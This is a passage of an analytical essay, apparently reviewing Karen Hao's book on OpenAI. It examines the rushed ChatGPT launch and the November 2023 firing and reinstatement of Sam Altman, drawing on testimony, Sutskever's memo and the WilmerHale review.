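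Whether Hao's conclusion holds depends on what she counts as substance. Both companies build ever larger models, sell them, and need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is what matters on her empire thesis. The people who left thought it also mattered whether an AI company's leaders would keep a promise to hold back when keeping it was expensive. Anthropic had an early chance to show that it would. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, later credited it with delaying its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something equally capable.

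### ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot first, and according to Hao it hurried partly because its leaders heard a rumour in November 2022 that Anthropic was about to release one. The rumour was false, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023.

OpenAI already had most of what it needed for ChatGPT. Staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and spent two weeks getting it ready, according to a history of the launch published by Techyes (2024). Nobody had yet tested the system's security weaknesses, so they concentrated on red teaming, or attacking the system to find out how it fails. Nick Turley, who worked on the product, recalled that they planned to release it and review what they had learned after the holiday. He said he would not have released it just before a holiday if he had expected it to succeed.

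Turley and Hao give different reasons for the launch, but the two are compatible. Wanting to learn from users explains why OpenAI released a chatbot, and the rumour would explain the rush. Executives could have been thinking about Anthropic without telling everyone who worked over Thanksgiving.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November as a "research preview". The highest guess among employees was 100,000 users, Capital Brief noted a year later, citing *The Atlantic*. Hao reports that OpenAI had prepared server capacity for that many. A million people signed up within five days, and 100 million were using it within two months.

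Quartz describes OpenAI at the time as a little-known start-up with 300 employees. According to Intelligibberish's account of the book, barely a dozen of them worked on trust and safety, too few to monitor millions of users. The company needed more people, but its leaders disagreed about how many. Altman's preference for small teams now conflicted with the needs of managers whose staff could not keep up.

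Hundreds of people still joined the company after the launch, many from product, sales and marketing, Fortune (2024) reported. Most of these recruits strengthened the start-up group, one of the three Hao describes. Unlike many longer-serving colleagues, who had joined a research laboratory, they came to a company known for a famous product.

Hao sees this growth as a main cause of the crisis of November 2023. ChatGPT brought in customers and money, which strengthened the case for releasing products quickly. It also left the safety staff with far more to check and less time to check it. She first made the connection in an article with Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic*, within days of Altman's firing. Willison (2023) thought their article strongly supported the theory that the firing resulted from deep disagreements over commercial speed and safety.

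The growth can explain why those disagreements got worse, but it does not explain the distrust of Altman himself, which Amodei was recording in his notes more than three years before ChatGPT existed.

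## The firing and return of Altman, 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, the board's chair, worked for OpenAI. The three independent directors, who had no jobs there, were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify in Musk v. Altman, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the nonprofit's mission.

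Altman and Brockman were sure to object, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote, which he was more than willing to give. In his sworn deposition of October 2025, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most directors were plainly friendly with Altman. Several of those directors then left. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Altman's biographer Hagey described a year-long struggle over board seats. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI #12* that Altman let three allies leave the board without replacing them, a strange lapse for someone with his reputation for corporate politics.

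### Sutskever and the bunker

Hao's account of the causes starts with Sutskever's growing belief that AGI was near. The Atlantic published this part of the book in May 2025 as "We're Definitely Going to Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI". By the summer of 2023 Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, according to Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, a digest of the extract. When he began a sentence to a group of new researchers with "Once we all get into the bunker", one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. He answered that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and that going in would be optional (Futurism). He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection (Fortune, 2025).

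Hao's account of this relies on the memories of people who were there. It shows how seriously Sutskever took AGI and helps explain why he cared so much about who ran the company, but it isn't a complaint about Altman. Hao reports that Sutskever told three directors he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", as Slashdot quotes it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz printed almost the same remark in their New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which drew on Amodei's notes and on memos by Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes the investigation. The New Yorker's version supports Hao's, although the same director may have told all three reporters.

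### The memo

In late September Sutskever emailed Toner asking to talk. On the phone he hesitated, then told her, "You should talk to Mira more", referring to Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The blogger lennxa quotes this detail from Hagey in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*. Toner later testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever confided in her, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

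Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. In Hagey's account, as Zvi summarizes it, Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's grievance was that Altman had told both him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Altman gave the two of them conflicting accounts of how the company would run.

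The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Farrow and Marantz describe about 70 pages of material, perhaps because Sutskever also wrote a separate memo about Brockman. He sent the memo about Altman by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

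OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed the memo's weakness in the deposition. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim that Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, but didn't check it with Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo also blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demand to run all research and have Brockman fired, which is a charge of indecision rather than lying.

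Sutskever's accusation that Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review has since become much stronger. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by the Deployment Safety Board. This joint OpenAI and Microsoft body was meant to review models before release. Murati asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, who answered on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he knew about this only second-hand, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review after all. But *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati, who had heard the claim from Altman himself, testified under oath in 2026 that it was false. Her testimony and Kwon's message are good evidence that Altman misstated the lawyers'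 view, though they can't exclude a misunderstanding. OpenAI says the matter was "not a big deal".

### What the independent directors had found

The independent directors already had reasons to distrust Altman. Hao reports that they had discovered he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's procedures. Others have since reported the details.

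At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork. Hagey reports that the panel had approved only one of three. Farrow and Marantz identify two it had not approved, one that let users adapt the model to particular tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early model before completing the required review. Altman had not mentioned the breach in many hours of briefings. Zvi's summary of Hagey says Altman allowed the test in India, while Farrow and Marantz make only the lesser charge that he failed to tell the board.

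Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it without telling them. Her testimony supports Toner's account, though Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). In Altman's favour, OpenAI's staff had not foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be, so he may not have thought the launch worth reporting. The directors also learned late that Altman owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and attributed to taxes.

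The accusation that Zvi considers sufficient to justify firing Altman concerns Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over it. McCauley had not said this. Altman could have made a respectable case against Toner without citing McCauley. Sutskever testified that he thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

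### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read a short statement dismissing him. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had voted with Sutskever. The four also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay at the company, and he resigned that day. Murati became interim chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them, but that they gave no details. Their lawyers had advised them to say no more. Employees met that afternoon to find out what Altman had done, but learned little else.

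The directors did not give their reasons even to Murati. Hagey writes that they kept quiet largely to protect her as their source, but Zvi points out that this does not explain why they couldn't tell her. Microsoft learned of the firing moments before the announcement. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he could not get a clear reason from the directors and thought it "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Within hours the investment firm Thrive suspended a deal that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Thrive suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

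By Saturday Altman was running what he called a government-in-exile from his house in San Francisco, with lawyers in a home office next to his bedroom. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them of an "evil coup".

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever remembered a call about it with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He recalled being very unhappy with the idea, while his fellow directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He didn't know who had approached whom. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

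On Sunday 19 November, negotiations over Altman's return failed. The directors stood by their decision in a statement that blamed his behaviour and lack of transparency, according to The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*. They replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, news broke that Altman was going to Microsoft to lead an AI research group and that Brockman would go with him.

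On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the directors to resign and for Altman to return, Good Morning America reported. Most of the staff threatened to follow him. Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, and Sutskever wrote online, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Fortune (2024)). He testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the firing. Sutskever corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

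The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board, and Brockman got his job back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, formerly chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him as new directors. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation. Altman had resisted one, telling two people that it would make him look guilty, although he denies this.

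Altman also helped choose the people who would oversee the investigation. He had texted Nadella to propose Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as the board, with Taylor in charge of the inquiry. Microsoft's leaders commented on other candidates. *‘Strong, strong no’*, the title of GeekWire's article, was the response of Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to the suggestion of Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business.

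### Why a lawful decision did not hold

Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained. When Sutskever changed his mind, the other three still had a majority and could lawfully have kept Altman out, but they could not make anyone work for his successor.

Employees could accept Microsoft's offer of jobs, and the share sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. American Bazaar reported that Nadella began preparing to hire OpenAI's executives and much of its staff almost as soon as he heard of the firing. He testified that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band" and keep OpenAI's staff from joining Google or Musk. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing. Nadella said that if OpenAI collapsed, the technology would not disappear, because Microsoft had a stake in it. The directors had no similar fallback after the talks with Anthropic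 failed. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella was already calling for changes to OpenAI's governance on Monday evening, saying "surprises are bad".

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply horrified many people, but it followed from the structure the founders had chosen. The directors' duty was to the mission, and a charity that could never risk its company would have had little control over it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not such a case.

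The employees' letter is strong evidence of whom they wanted to work for but poor evidence about Altman's honesty, because most of those who signed didn't know what he was accused of. Colleagues called some who hesitated and pleaded with them to sign. Murati, who did know, testified that Altman was at times deceptive and created chaos, but that she had wanted him to stay and feared "the company completely blowing up". She replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman texted her during those five days to ask whether things were going well or badly.

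### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024 and returned Altman to the board. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board's announcement on 17 November had accurately stated its reasons. OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had misled the board.

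WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had fired Altman. It found that they had hurried, warned none of the important parties, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond. Sutskever's deposition supports this criticism. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. In the memo he had suggested people for them to talk to, but he did not recall any discussion of doing so. They could have questioned Kwon or Lightcap in an afternoon and would have had a better answer when Nadella and the staff asked for one on Friday.

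Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith" and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Farrow and Marantz learned from people involved that WilmerHale had briefed Taylor and Summers orally and had never written a report. Without one, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its investigators concluded. Six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency. One employee complained that the investigators cared about the days around the firing and not about the history of Altman's integrity. Taylor calls the review thorough and independent, and some of the lawyers also defend it.

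### Safety or honesty

Two directors who voted to fire Altman have explained why under oath, and both talked mainly about trust. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Zvi goes further and calls the claim that the board fired Altman over safety a false story that his allies spread. Some of them certainly did spread it, including Chris Lehane, who advised Altman that weekend and blamed a coup by effective altruists.

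Distrust of Altman and fear of AGI are harder to separate as explanations for the vote than Zvi allows, because some of the best-documented complaints concern what Altman said about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Directors who can't believe the chief executive can't tell whether anyone has tested a model. But the directors also objected to the investment fund and to a statement Altman allegedly falsely attributed to McCauley, and neither had anything to do with whether a model was dangerous. Distrust is therefore the better explanation of the vote. Fear of AGI explains why Sutskever, in particular, thought the distrust so urgent. According to 97.9 WEVE, he testified that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", and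 he counted building AGI safely among those goals.

Altman rejects the charge of deception. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). When Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused him of deceiving people, Altman said he didn't know what they had said but disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury did not rule on his honesty. People on a call with him after the firing remember the directors pressing him to admit to a pattern of deception, and Altman answering that he couldn't change his personality. One director took this as an admission that he would go on lying. Altman doesn't recall the exchange, and suggests he may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

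Hao's first account, a November 2023 *Atlantic* article written with Warzel, put more weight on the conflict between safety and commerce than her book does. It drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Hendrix noted, and described Altman and Brockman pressing for more commercialisation while Sutskever worried about the mission. Employees could see that conflict every day, but few knew what the directors had been discussing in private. The book adds those discussions and what the directors discovered about Altman, and most of this new material has held up well against the documents and testimony released since. Hao still opens with Sutskever and his bunker, which gives the fear of AGI a larger part in the firing than Toner and McCauley gave it under oath.
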